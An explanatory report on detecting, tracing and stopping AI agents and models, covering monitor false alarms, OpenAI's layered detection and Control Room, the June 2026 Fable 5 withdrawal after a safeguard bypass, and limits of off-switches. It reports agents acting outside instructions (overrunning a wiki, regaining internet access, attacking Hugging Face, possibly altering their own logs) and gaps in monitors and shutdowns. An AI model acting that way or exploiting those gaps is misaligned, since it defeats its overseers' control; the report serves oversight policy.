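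The catch rate in the example may be too high. Axios reports that Anthropic's monitoring caught 50% of malicious behaviour in the company's tests. At that rate, the example would produce five true alarms and the same 10,000 false ones. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI cannot yet confidently measure how much its own monitoring misses in open-ended real traffic.

Suppose the provider adopted OpenAI's internal rule and paused every flagged session that its staff could not clear within 30 minutes. If each alarm took ten minutes to check, 10,000 alarms would take 1,667 hours, or a full working day for more than 200 people. With fewer staff, the provider would pause thousands of harmless sessions because nobody had reached them in time.

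If each of the wholesaler's 40 workflows ran 100 sessions a day, a monitor with an error rate of only 0.1% would wrongly flag about four sessions a day. If the provider responded to each flag by cutting off the API key that all 40 workflows share, they would all stop about four times a day, even though none of the wholesaler's agents had done anything wrong.

The remedy is to check again before acting. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) sets out the layers of checks that OpenAI uses internally. According to NDTV Profit, quick classifiers look for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity and accept some false alarms to miss less. An AI reviewer then reads the recent conversation and tool use, and passes suspicious cases to an investigating agent that reconstructs what happened. OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the classifiers let through,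 in case they missed something. Activity from the most important training runs and the internal coding agents goes straight to the reviewer.

In the invented example, suppose each further check keeps 90% of the true alarms and throws out 99% of the false ones.

| After | True alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| First monitor | 9 | 10,000 |
| Second check | 8.1 | 100 |
| Third check | 7.3 | 1 |

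Now almost nine alarms in ten are true, and a small team could examine all of them. But the provider misses nearly three dangerous sessions a day instead of one, and each check adds time. These figures hold only if the checks make unrelated mistakes, so the real gain would probably be smaller. If one program flags a harmless session, such as a security company testing its own defences, the next may well flag it too.

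Stopping an agent automatically on the first flag makes sense only if a mistaken stop does little harm. OpenAI has described a monitor for long-running sessions that pauses the work and alerts the user, who can let it continue if the alarm was false. A pause of a few minutes is tolerable when an agent is checking invoices, and it keeps a stray agent from going further in the meantime. But a criminal would let the agent continue, so the provider has to decide for itself when it suspects abuse. Anything longer than a brief pause then needs further checks or human review, unless the possible harm is so fast and so large that many false stops are acceptable.

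It is not known how often agents are stopped by mistake in practice. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not published how often it uses Control Room to end jobs or how many interventions followed false alerts. Anyone drafting a rule that requires automatic stops would need those figures for customers' agents as well as for research jobs, because mistakenly pausing a customer's agent delays someone else's work rather than OpenAI's own.

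### Knowing who the customer is

An alarm at a model provider leads to an account, but the account may reveal little about who is behind it. A know-your-customer check tests the name on the account, for example against an identity document or a company register. This makes tracing quicker and a ban harder to escape, because the provider can recognise a banned customer who opens a new account.

The United States came close to requiring such checks of cloud providers in January 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed a rule to implement the identity checks and training reports called for in Executive Order 14110. The rule would have required American providers and their foreign resellers to collect and verify foreign customers' details, including payment sources, telephone numbers and network addresses. The training reports would have covered large AI models that could assist malicious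 cyber activity.

The department had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. An older order from January 2021, number 13984, also called for identity checks and remained in place. The proposed rule appears never to have become binding. It would have applied mainly to companies that rent out computing infrastructure, rather than to model providers that only answer an agent's calls through an API.

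Know-your-customer checks would not have helped in either of OpenAI's cases, because the company knew who the deployer was. They might have helped against the espionage group by making each replacement account more expensive to set up, but they probably would not have kept it out, since a state can supply its operatives with genuine-looking companies and papers. The checks are more likely to work against people with fewer resources, such as a fraudster who opens a new account each time the last one closes.

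Resellers create another gap. If the shop buys its refund agent from a software firm, the model provider may have verified the firm but not know that the shop exists. A requirement to identify "the customer" would then lead investigators to the firm, which would have to look up the shop in its own records. The 2024 proposal included foreign resellers for this reason, but each extra company in the chain still adds a request and a delay.

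### Labels for agents

Know-your-customer checks start from an account, but a victim usually has only traffic from an unknown program. In September 2026 outside researchers reported finding about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They rebuilt deleted pages from the site's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. Few victims could count on volunteers to investigate for them in this way.

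An *agent identifier* would shorten the search. Alan Chan and colleagues included identifiers among the measures in *Visibility into AI Agents* and developed the idea in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). They propose giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single session, an identifier and making information about that instance available to anyone who deals with it, partly because people may not know whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system. They think identifiers are most warranted when a system can have a large effect, for example by moving money or contacting people.

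If the shop's refund agent carried an identifier, the payment company could see which agent had requested the refund, look up its host and report a problem immediately. The identifier need not reveal the shop's name to everyone. It could be a number that only the host can match to a customer, as a phone company matches a phone number to a subscriber.

OpenAI already uses something similar internally. Raj reports that under Control Room, every research job receives a unique number, which it includes in each request for a model's output. When a monitor flags a job, the stop order includes the same number, and the system refuses that job's further requests. Tracing takes almost no time because one company issues the numbers, checks them and runs the models.

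On the open internet, no single company does all this. Websites, payment companies and hosts would have to agree on a format for identifiers and a way to detect forgeries. An agent acting outside its instructions might not present its identifier at all, and one that used someone else's login, as in the attack on Hugging Face, would look like that person. Identifiers therefore help most with agents whose deployers are careless rather than hostile.

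Labels could still help indirectly with agents that don't carry them. If most legitimate agents were labelled, a bank could treat an unlabelled program with more suspicion, perhaps by limiting how much money it may move. But it is difficult to tell an unlabelled agent from a person. A bank would obstruct legitimate customers if it mistook them for agents, and if it asked everyone to prove they were human, it would collect identity data from millions of people to catch a few programs.

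### What inspection costs in privacy

A monitor has to read an agent's work to judge it. For the refund agent, that work includes customers' names, addresses and complaints. OpenAI's internal investigating agent can review an agent's whole history, and for sensitive work a further automated check compares the transcript with network records. Within OpenAI, most of that material belongs to the company. If a provider applied the same methods to its customers' agents, it would be examining the affairs of people who never chose to deal with it and may not know it exists.

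IT Brief UK reports that under OpenAI's approach only interactions that look problematic reach human reviewers. How well this protects privacy depends on the number of false alarms. In the invented example, people would read about 10,000 harmless sessions a day if they checked every first flag, but about one a day if they read only sessions still flagged after the third check. More accurate screening therefore protects privacy as well as saving labour. Machines would still read far more sessions than people, since a 5% random sample of 10 million daily sessions is half a million.

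Cloud providers have largely promised not to look at customers' content, so model providers are left to do most of the reading unless the rules make better use of records that omit it. The payment company can see refunds jump without reading the complaints, and the wholesaler's supplier could have noticed 60 orders for the same pallet. A log of the time, account, tool and amount would often be enough to raise an alarm or trace an agent. It would help less against an espionage agent, whose individual steps can look like ordinary technical work.

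How long a provider keeps its records is just as contentious. OpenAI found the Medicare access after 54 days by reviewing its own agents' activity. If a customer's agent had entered the portal on 18 June, OpenAI would probably have deleted the record by 18 July under its default 30-day limit, more than three weeks before the review that found the intrusion. Keeping all records for 90 days would have preserved it, but would also have meant storing three times as much of everyone else's correspondence.

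## Carrying out a stop and restoring service

Once a provider has traced a dangerous agent or model, it has to stop it without causing further harm, and someone later has to decide whether to restart it. The best documented stop of a widely deployed model is Anthropic's withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. Anthropic stopped two whole models rather than a single agent, but the company, government officials and users all described what happened, some with times to the minute.

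### The withdrawal of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, had classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests. According to Perez, these diverted questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of organisations could use it for defensive cybersecurity work.

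Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on 11 June. The events of 12 June went as follows, in US Eastern time.

| 12 June | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:00 pm | The government telephones Anthropic and gives it 90 minutes to take both models down |
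| 2:30 pm | The 90 minutes run out |
| 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives a written directive |
| 9:01 pm | A user still has access to Fable 5 |
| 9:59 pm | The same user's access through the API ends |

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes an Anthropic source about the telephone call, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time of the directive. The user was Willison (2026), who ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute until it failed.

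The government demanded a withdrawal within 90 minutes, but Anthropic cut off access about nine hours after the call and 4 hours 38 minutes after the written order. It is unclear how much of that time was spent on engineering, because executives were also arguing their case to the administration.

Accounts differ on how much warning Anthropic had. An official told Axios that the administration had already spent hours that morning trying to get the company to pull the model. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government had given no sign before the ultimatum that it saw a national security threat.

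The directive required government approval before Anthropic made either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. It did not order a general shutdown, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Better know-your-customer checks might not have solved this, because when the customer is a business, the provider would need to know the nationality of every employee or customer of that business who uses the model.

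### The dispute over the reason

According to Anthropic, the letter cited national security but gave no details. One official told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" and said the episode would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access. Officials also claim in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that the company had failed to honour a recent executive order on cybersecurity.

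Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow, that the weaknesses it revealed were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. The company argued that if one such finding justified a recall, no developer could release a new model. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

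Anthropic's later tests of its own product supported the company on the narrow point. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tried, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single attack demonstration in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report, which Anthropic had shown her, and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with it. Neither her assessment nor the test results settle whether the government was right to worry before anyone had run the tests, when it had a report from a major cloud company about a model three days old.

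### What users lost, and the return

Records from companies that had built on Fable 5 suggest that the disruption was limited, although Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes the blackout as unprecedented and deeply jarring for developers. Notion, which makes workplace software, disabled the model and moved customers' agents to Anthropic's older Opus 4.8, according to a copy of its notice in Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026). The record lists the incident as "minor", but it lasted almost 19 days. Customers who reached Fable 5 through the web-hosting company Netlify instead had requests fail, according to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026).

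Security specialists objected more strongly. More than 300 of them signed an open letter arguing that the order deprived defenders of a valuable tool while their adversaries were advancing, according to corsummit (2026). In CX Today's *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity*, an executive warns that dependence could have far-reaching consequences for European hospitals, energy providers and banks, but does not report an outage.

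The episode was probably less disruptive than withdrawing a model that businesses had relied on for a year would be. Fable 5 had been public for three days, so few firms can have built much around it, and all of Anthropic's other models remained available.

Service came back in stages. On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, for a set of US organisations. This version presumably came back first because the government could judge its few users one by one. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's own services on 1 July, as Bove (2026) also reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's clouds had to wait longer.

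### Why a sudden stop can do harm

Perez compares four kinds of stop. Stopping an escalator is simple because it is usually safe. Operators must shut down a process plant in the right sequence. At a chemical works, for example, shutting off the cooling water while a reaction is still running may cause an explosion. On a railway, a halted train obstructs the next one, so signallers have to hold the traffic behind it. The fourth kind is stopping an AI agent, where several parties share control and the system may work around the attempt to halt it.

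Stopping an agent can leave a task half done, as in a plant, and cause problems elsewhere, as on a railway. Suppose the wholesaler with 40 workflows stops its stock agent halfway through an order. The order may be left half placed, while the delivery agent keeps giving customers dates that depend on stock nobody has ordered.

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology warned on 12 November 2026 that the broader a kill switch's effect, the more collateral damage it may cause (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026, *AI Kill Switches*). They accept that an agent that has escaped without its host's knowledge may require several broad measures at once, whereas a provider can often deal with a malicious customer by restricting API access. They advise officials to establish where the incident comes from, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who controls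 that measure and how to reach them, and how to verify the result.

Even reaching the right person can take time. According to Digital Today, Politico reported that officials needed about an hour and a quarter to get Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the phone, nearly as long as the deadline they later set. A duty officer with authority to act would have been easier to reach.

### Choosing the measure and reaching a safe state

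The June directive was written to cut off only some users, but in practice it cut off all of them because it sorted users by nationality, which the host could not identify. Before issuing such an order, an authority can ask the host which groups it can separate. Hosts can usually separate accounts, models and types of request. A host can spot this mistake early by comparing the number of people a measure would cut off with the number the order targets.

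Anthropic may have had a narrower option than removing the models. According to Herrera and Nolan, the administration demanded that Anthropic either fix the bypass or remove the models. The fix took more than two weeks to complete. In the meantime, Anthropic could perhaps have sent every request that touched on cybersecurity to Opus 4.8, though this would have meant refusing a lot of harmless work. It is unknown whether officials would have accepted this.

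The next step is to bring running tasks to a *safe state*, in which the system does no further harm and leaves no dangerous task half done. The EU's AI Act uses the term, but Perez notes that such rules rarely specify what counts as a safe state. An agent's safe state depends on its task, which the deployer knows but the model provider mostly doesn't.

The shop's refund agent requests the payment in its second model call and writes the apology in its third. If the program marks the order as refunded only after the third call, and the model provider cuts the shop off between the second and third, the customer has the £35 but the order isn't marked as refunded. If five refunds are at that point, a restarted agent could pay all five again and lose the shop £175.

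The shop can avoid this in two ways:

- **Stop in sequence.** The program accepts no new messages, finishes any refund it has already paid, cancels the rest, and only then gives up its payment credential and its access to the model.
- **Number each refund.** The program sends the payment company a unique reference with every request, and the company rejects any reference it has already paid. This works even when the stop comes without notice.

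Stopping an agent in steps gives a dangerous one time to do more harm. If the agent is refunding people who never bought anything, the shop should revoke its payment credential first and correct the records afterwards. If it is breaking into another company's servers, the host should cut it off immediately and accept that some tasks will be left half done. Those tasks show up as mismatches between two sets of records, such as refund payments with no matching refund in the order system.

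In June, programs had no such chance to finish. Willison's script received a normal answer at about 9:58 and an error message on its next try, a minute later. The State of AI reports that running sessions failed while new requests went to a weaker model. The claim about new requests seems to be wrong for the API, which returned an error recommending Opus 4.8 instead of switching Willison to it.

### Keeping evidence and warning users

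Investigators need the agent's logs, the software around it and the model's *weights* (the trained parameters that determine its behavior). Anthropic could test the bypass and its repair only because it had withdrawn Fable 5 from users without destroying it. Logs alone may not be enough. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a workshop run by NIST, the US standards agency, pointed out that incidents are hard to reproduce because an AI system may behave differently under similar conditions.

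Routine deletion often destroys evidence. Servers that delete themselves after each job are good for security, but the host has to copy them first to preserve any evidence on them. Records also expire at the end of their retention period. Anthropic kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, so records from launch day would have been due for deletion around 9 July, just over a week after the model's return. If the dispute had lasted longer, someone would have had to suspend the deletions. Missing records show up as gaps in the sequence of log entries, or as a log that ends before the stop does.

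An agent may also be able to alter its own records. The TechRadar article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, advises companies to rely on logs that the agent can't reach, from the systems it acts on, and to treat the agent's own account of its actions as an unverified claim. For the refund agent, those logs are the payment company's records.

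Users need to know what has stopped, why, and what they can use instead. People who read Anthropic's statement on 12 June had about an hour's notice, since Willison was already quoting it at 9:01 pm. Others learned of the stop from an error, and Netlify didn't post a notice until more than six hours after Willison lost access. Netlify marked the incident "resolved" on 15 June, over two weeks before Fable 5 came back, so a closed notice is poor evidence that service has returned. If a customer is malicious, the host should instead cut off the account before telling anyone.

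### Confirming the stop

A host that has sent a stop command doesn't yet know whether it worked. Willison's script was a crude but sound test, because it kept sending the model requests until they failed. It covered only one account and one route. To confirm the June withdrawal fully, someone would have had to repeat the test on each cloud service that resold the models.

Stopping an agent takes more than a refusal from the model. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes a "stand-down drill", which checks that an agent told to stop has ceased all activity and can no longer reach any system. It recommends testing agents in groups, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face did things together that tests of single agents could have missed. NIST's workshop raised the similar problem that isolating one machine may not contain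 an agent with access to many connected services. Responders therefore also have to revoke the agent's credentials.

The clearest sign that a stop is incomplete is a later entry in another system's records. If the wholesaler halts its stock agent at noon and the supplier receives an order at 12:04, either the queue or a second copy of the agent is still running.

### Conditions for a restart

Nobody appears to have set the conditions for Fable 5's return when it was withdrawn. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials at first insisted on safeguards that no one could bypass. Many security experts think no current model can meet that condition. If they are right, the condition amounts to a permanent ban. Talks had reached an impasse by the Tuesday after the withdrawal.

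The eventual settlement was more modest. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, prompt notice of serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research.

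Blocking 99% of attempts may not stop someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would succeed at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Anthropic adds that when an attempt does get through, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Repeated attempts would also stand out in the logs. A restart condition should therefore cover the share of attempts blocked, what a successful attempt yields, and whether the provider would notice someone trying.

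Anthropic is drafting a scale for such judgements with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would score a bypass on four points: how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Fable 5's bypass would score low on the first point if Anthropic's tests are right. The companies drafting the scale sell or host AI models, so an authority that adopted it would want its own testers to do the scoring.

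Perez examined 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements on stopping, and none fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume.

A restart can also go wrong at the customer's end. Agents on Cosmic, a platform for managing websites, had moved automatically to Opus 4.8 and stayed there after 1 July unless their owners switched them back, according to Cosmic's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* (2026). This was harmless for Cosmic's customers, but it is worse if every waiting task runs as soon as the service returns. A deployer can clear the queue first, restart a few agents, and compare their actions with the records before restarting the rest.

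### Fallback models and manual work

In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (2026), Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio said that firms should avoid depending on a single provider where they can and look for alternative models. They first need an inventory of which processes use which model. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security said smaller companies are more exposed because they tend to depend on the same few models.

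An older model from the same provider is the easiest substitute because the credential and contract stay the same. This was enough for Notion in June, but it doesn't help if the whole provider is down or an authority stops all its models. A second supplier covers those cases but costs more to maintain, and it may rent servers from the same cloud provider as the first. Either substitute may respond differently to the same instructions, so a deployer should test it in advance and give it tighter limits at first. The shop might cut the agent's refund budget from £500 a day to £100 until someone has checked the first day's work.

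Automatic fallback can undo a stop. If a model provider halts the wholesaler's faulty stock agent, but the program switches to a second provider whenever a call fails, the agent will keep ordering kettles. The program needs to distinguish "this model is unavailable" from "this agent must stop", and hosts could send a different error code for each. That only helps if the deployer wants to comply. Otherwise, the first provider would have to warn the second, or someone would have to block the agent's tools.

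Manual work is the last resort. The wholesaler's agents handle 4,000 sessions a day, 100 for each of its 40 workflows. If one employee could handle 50 a day, replacing all the agents would take 80 people. If only five workflows were urgent, ten people could keep those running and leave invoice checks until later. Similarly, in a programme that is not specifically about AI, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, urges operators of water, energy and other critical systems to rehearse switching to manual operation and to be able to run in isolation for weeks or months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*.

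### The federal guide and rehearsals

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents act outside their instructions. The document uses "super intelligence" for AI, as a recent executive order requires of federal agencies. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) and The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describe its contents, which fall into five stages.

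| Stage | Main recommendations |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Give agents only the access they need; build ways to block, contain or end their activity quickly; hold drills; bring in outside auditors |
| Detect | Define what each agent may do; plant decoys that reveal an agent outside its limits; test the monitors |
| Respond | Write shutdown policies that also cover broken or disabled monitors; preserve model weights and the agent's environment for investigators |
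| Recover | Before restarting agents, check that monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work |
| Report | Meet any legal duty to report; share incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA voluntarily; tell the public early where appropriate |

The guide also recommends that work start or resume only when senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. That recommendation would have been useful to OpenAI in July, when it rebuilt an overloaded software store and its agents used the store to get back onto the internet.

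The guide is less useful to someone who hosts other people's agents. It is mainly for organisations that train and test highly capable agents, though it says it may also apply to deployers. Its definition of a control incident covers only "uninstructed" actions, which excludes anything an attacker told the agent to do. The Hugging Face attack fits this definition, but the 2025 espionage campaign, in which people directed the agents, and the bypass of Fable 5 do not. The Mitiga executive also criticises the guide for leaving agents' identities and access tokens, through which deployed agents do most of their work, off its list of places to monitor.

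MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering a two-part revision of its standard guide to incident response, with one part on cybersecurity and possibly another on misuse and malfunction. Participants in NIST's workshop also wanted clear responsibilities across vendors. This matters for hosted agents because no single company can carry out every step of a stop.

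Few organisations seem to have practised stopping an agent. ITPro cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, in which 79% had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks had forecast 60%. The company has an interest in the subject, but the result is plausible because a drill interrupts real work. Matthew Rogers, a CISA specialist, argues in MeriTalk's *CISA Preps CI Fortify Recovery Guidance, Urges Testing* that short, isolated tests can give false confidence and that operators don't know whether a plan works until they try it on the whole system.

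The wholesaler could start with a small drill on a quiet Sunday. It could suspend the stock agent's identity, have the agent attempt a £1 test order and see whether the ordering system rejects it. It could then check that the other 39 workflows are still running, and measure how long it takes to restore the stock agent. A later drill would include the model provider, with someone calling its emergency contact to see who answers.

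## Agents that no cooperating host can reach

The wholesaler's drill relies on a host that exists, answers the phone and wants to help. A fraudster whose AI agent sends fake invoices to small firms may have no such host. How far anyone can stop him depends on where the model and the agent's program run, and which country's law covers each machine.

### Who can still stop what

A *closed model* is one whose maker keeps the trained parameters private, so every call has to go through the maker or a company it has authorised. The table starts with closed models and moves towards arrangements with fewer hosts.

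| Deployment | Hosts that can stop the agent | What remains if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model through its maker's API | The maker; also the cloud provider, if the program runs on a rented server | Tools, such as payment and email accounts |
| Closed model resold by a cloud | The cloud that holds the customer's account; the maker, by withdrawing the model from that cloud | Tools |
| Open-weight model on a rented server | The cloud provider | Tools and the server's internet connection |
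| Open-weight model on the user's own hardware | None | Tools, the internet connection and the power supply |
| Any of these abroad | The same companies, if they or their governments agree | Tools and accounts held with domestic companies |

When a cloud provider resells a model, both the provider and the model's developer can stop an agent that runs on it, but the developer may see little of what the agent does, so the provider has to do more of the monitoring. According to Ansari, Google runs its own abuse monitoring and has special consent and revocation terms for designated models, including Claude Mythos and Claude Fable. An authority that wants one customer cut off should therefore contact the cloud provider first.

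A customer who runs an open-weight model on a rented server controls the model and can remove its filters. The cloud provider can still stop it from running there by closing the account, however the customer has modified it. A company that serves open-weight models through an API can likewise refuse a customer's calls.

When the model and the program both run on the fraudster's own machines, no hosting provider can shut the agent down. Ansari concludes that there is no shared means of monitoring such systems, and that governments would have to fall back on controls over the chips. Off-switches in the chips are only proposals so far, so it is left to the payment company to freeze the fraudster's account, the email company to close his mailbox, and the police to seize the machines if they find them.

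An agent abroad may still depend on a domestic company. Suppose the fraudster is in Brazil and uses an American company's closed model, which runs in an Irish data centre. The American company can refuse his requests to the model without help from Brazil or Ireland. If he used a foreign company's model in a foreign data centre, the United States might control only the supply of new chips, and withholding those would not stop him.

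### How existing controls fare against an unwilling deployer

Ansari's taxonomy covers 20 mechanisms for governing models in use. Six monitor what a system does, seven verify that the monitoring evidence is true, and seven enforce limits. Ansari rates 15 as deployable now, two as near-term, two as needing research and one as speculative. The off-switch, one of the 15, covers slowing or suspending a customer's access, retiring a version of a model and, in a catastrophe, closing the whole platform.

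"Deployable" means only that a major provider already sells the underlying technology. Ansari separately assesses whether each mechanism would hold against particular adversaries, and the table shows how many of the 20 mechanisms were rated adequate. A deployer here is someone who runs the model or builds it into a service, while a user only sends it requests.

| Adversary | Few resources | Moderate resources | State-level resources |
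|---|---|---|---|
| User | 13 | 6 | 3 |
| Deployer | 9 | 2 | 0 |

All seven enforcement mechanisms, including the off-switch, are adequate only against a deployer with few resources. Most depend on a cooperative platform, and a state can build its own platform. Against a state-level deployer, 17 of the 20 mechanisms are inadequate, and three offer partial protection: sealed hardware that certifies what it is running, cryptographic signatures on an agent's tool calls, and rate limits.

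The partial credit for rate limits seems generous. Ansari reasons that even a state must go through someone else's platform to reach commercial scale. But a state that wanted to break into 30 organisations, as in the 2025 espionage campaign, would not need that scale.

The counts are also one researcher's judgements. A second rater checked the readiness ratings for seven of the 20 mechanisms, agreeing exactly on five and rating the other two one step more cautiously, but did not check how well the mechanisms would withstand an adversary. The broad pattern is still credible because a provider controls only its own machines, so its off-switch works only on customers who need that provider.

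### How long control at each point lasts

Open-weight models limit how long a model provider's refusal to serve an agent matters. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better on an index that combines many benchmarks.

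This test is lenient towards open models. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times with resampled scores, and counted an open model as having caught up if it won in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open model's main score had to be higher, the lag would be six months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) made a rougher comparison using a different index, and found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months.

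The true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so the real gap would be nearly eight months rather than four. But private testers often run open models through outside services that may degrade their performance, which would exaggerate the gap.

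Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous ability on 1 January. If open models lag closed ones by four months, anyone who wants that ability before about 1 May has to go through a company that can refuse them. A six-month lag extends this period to about 1 July, and an eight-month lag to about 1 September. After that, a refused customer can switch to an open model that is about as capable. These dates are approximate because the lag is an average for general ability, and open models may gain a particular skill earlier or later.

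A refusal still has some effect after the lag has passed. The fraudster has to use roughly the previous generation of model, while his targets and their security companies can use the current one. That can protect the targets only if the current model is actually used, and small firms that receive fake invoices often won't use it.

Cloud providers' control should last longer because the leading open models need a lot of hardware. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026, according to Tunguz (2026). At one byte per parameter, holding the model alone would take 2.8 terabytes of memory, or 35 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would still need 18 chips. Most fraudsters would have to rent those chips from a company that can close their account.

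That need for hardware will shrink. Ansari reports that the computing power required to train a model to a fixed level of ability falls by roughly two-thirds each year, and that the cost of running models is falling even faster. If the number of chips needed for Kimi K3's level of ability fell at the same rate as training compute, it would drop from 35 to about 12 after one year, four after two and one or two after three. On that assumption, cloud providers would keep some control over an ability for about three years, compared with four months for the model provider.

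Large companies and governments already own enough chips to run agents without renting from a host. Some harmful work, which may well include writing fake invoices, needs only a small model that runs on an ordinary computer. Hosts therefore have the most control over abilities that are both new and expensive to run, at least when the person who wants them has to rent computing power.

### What happened when McColo lost its connection

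Network companies have cut off harmful customers before. McColo was a Californian hosting company whose customers included the controllers of several *botnets*, networks of hijacked computers that sent spam. Complaints to McColo achieved little. On 11 November 2008, its two internet providers, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric, disconnected it after seeing the results of a *Washington Post* investigation. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) cites reports that spam fell to as little as a third of its previous level.

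Clayton checked this against seven weeks of email at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Spam fell, but the benefit depended on how people filtered their mail. A filter that rejected messages to non-existent addresses had blocked up to 900,000 a day, and afterwards blocked about 50,000. Blacklists of known senders also caught a smaller share of the remaining spam. Someone who relied on those filters would have noticed a smaller improvement than the headline figure.

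Spam began to rise again after two weeks and took four months to return to its previous level, according to Google figures cited in *Spam levels recover* (Martin, 2009). A German email company reported a full recovery sooner, in the first week of February 2009, in a press release published by Dark Reading (*Eleven*, 2009).

Srizbi, a botnet that had once sent half of all spam, did not come back in the first weeks after the shutdown. A specialist quoted in eWeek's *Spam Levels Creep Back Up 2 Weeks After McColo Shutdown* predicted that spam would not return to its old level without it. But spam had returned to that level by March, after other botnets found new control servers or increased their output. Google's researchers also saw signs that spammers were building sturdier botnets that each sent fewer messages, to avoid a similar shutdown.

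Two companies still achieved a considerable gain by ending two contracts. If spam stayed two-thirds lower for two weeks and then returned to its earlier level at a constant rate by the end of the fourth month, the shutdown prevented as much spam as the world would normally have received in about six weeks.

McColo also shows that an uncooperative host may depend on cooperative companies. If a cloud provider refused to stop the fraudster's agent, the network companies that connect the provider's data centre to the internet could disconnect it. The model would keep running, but it could no longer send invoices to anyone outside. Every other customer of the data centre would also lose its connection, so this measure makes sense mainly against a host with few legitimate customers.

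### The displacement objection

Critics of such shutdowns argue that they mostly move the harm elsewhere. Evidence from *booters*, websites that sell attacks in which a flood of traffic knocks a target offline, partly supports them. After the authorities seized 15 booter domains, one service reappeared at a new address and was among the world's million most visited sites within three days, according to APNIC's *DDoS hide and seek* (2020). The seizures took away the websites' addresses but left the infrastructure used for the attacks in place. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Collier and colleagues, 2025) used millions of attack records, web traffic data and criminals' chats to study a much larger international operation, and found that it reduced attacks worldwide for at most about six weeks.

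The same researchers still see some use in takedowns. In Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025), they argue that it would be a win if booters stopped being easy tools for teenagers and served only committed criminals. They also see value in "ensuring the market never feels stable again". An earlier study by researchers at Cambridge and Strathclyde, described by Glasgow City of Science and Innovation, found that arrests and sentences produced only a small drop in attacks, while taking down infrastructure was associated with a sharper and longer one.

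The value of delaying an AI agent depends on the type of harm it could do. Spam and invoice fraud do damage roughly in proportion to their volume, so stopping them for six weeks prevents about six weeks of losses, even if they then return to their previous level. An agent that could disable a power grid needs to succeed only once, so delaying it for four months helps only if the grid's operators use the time to repair the weakness it would exploit.

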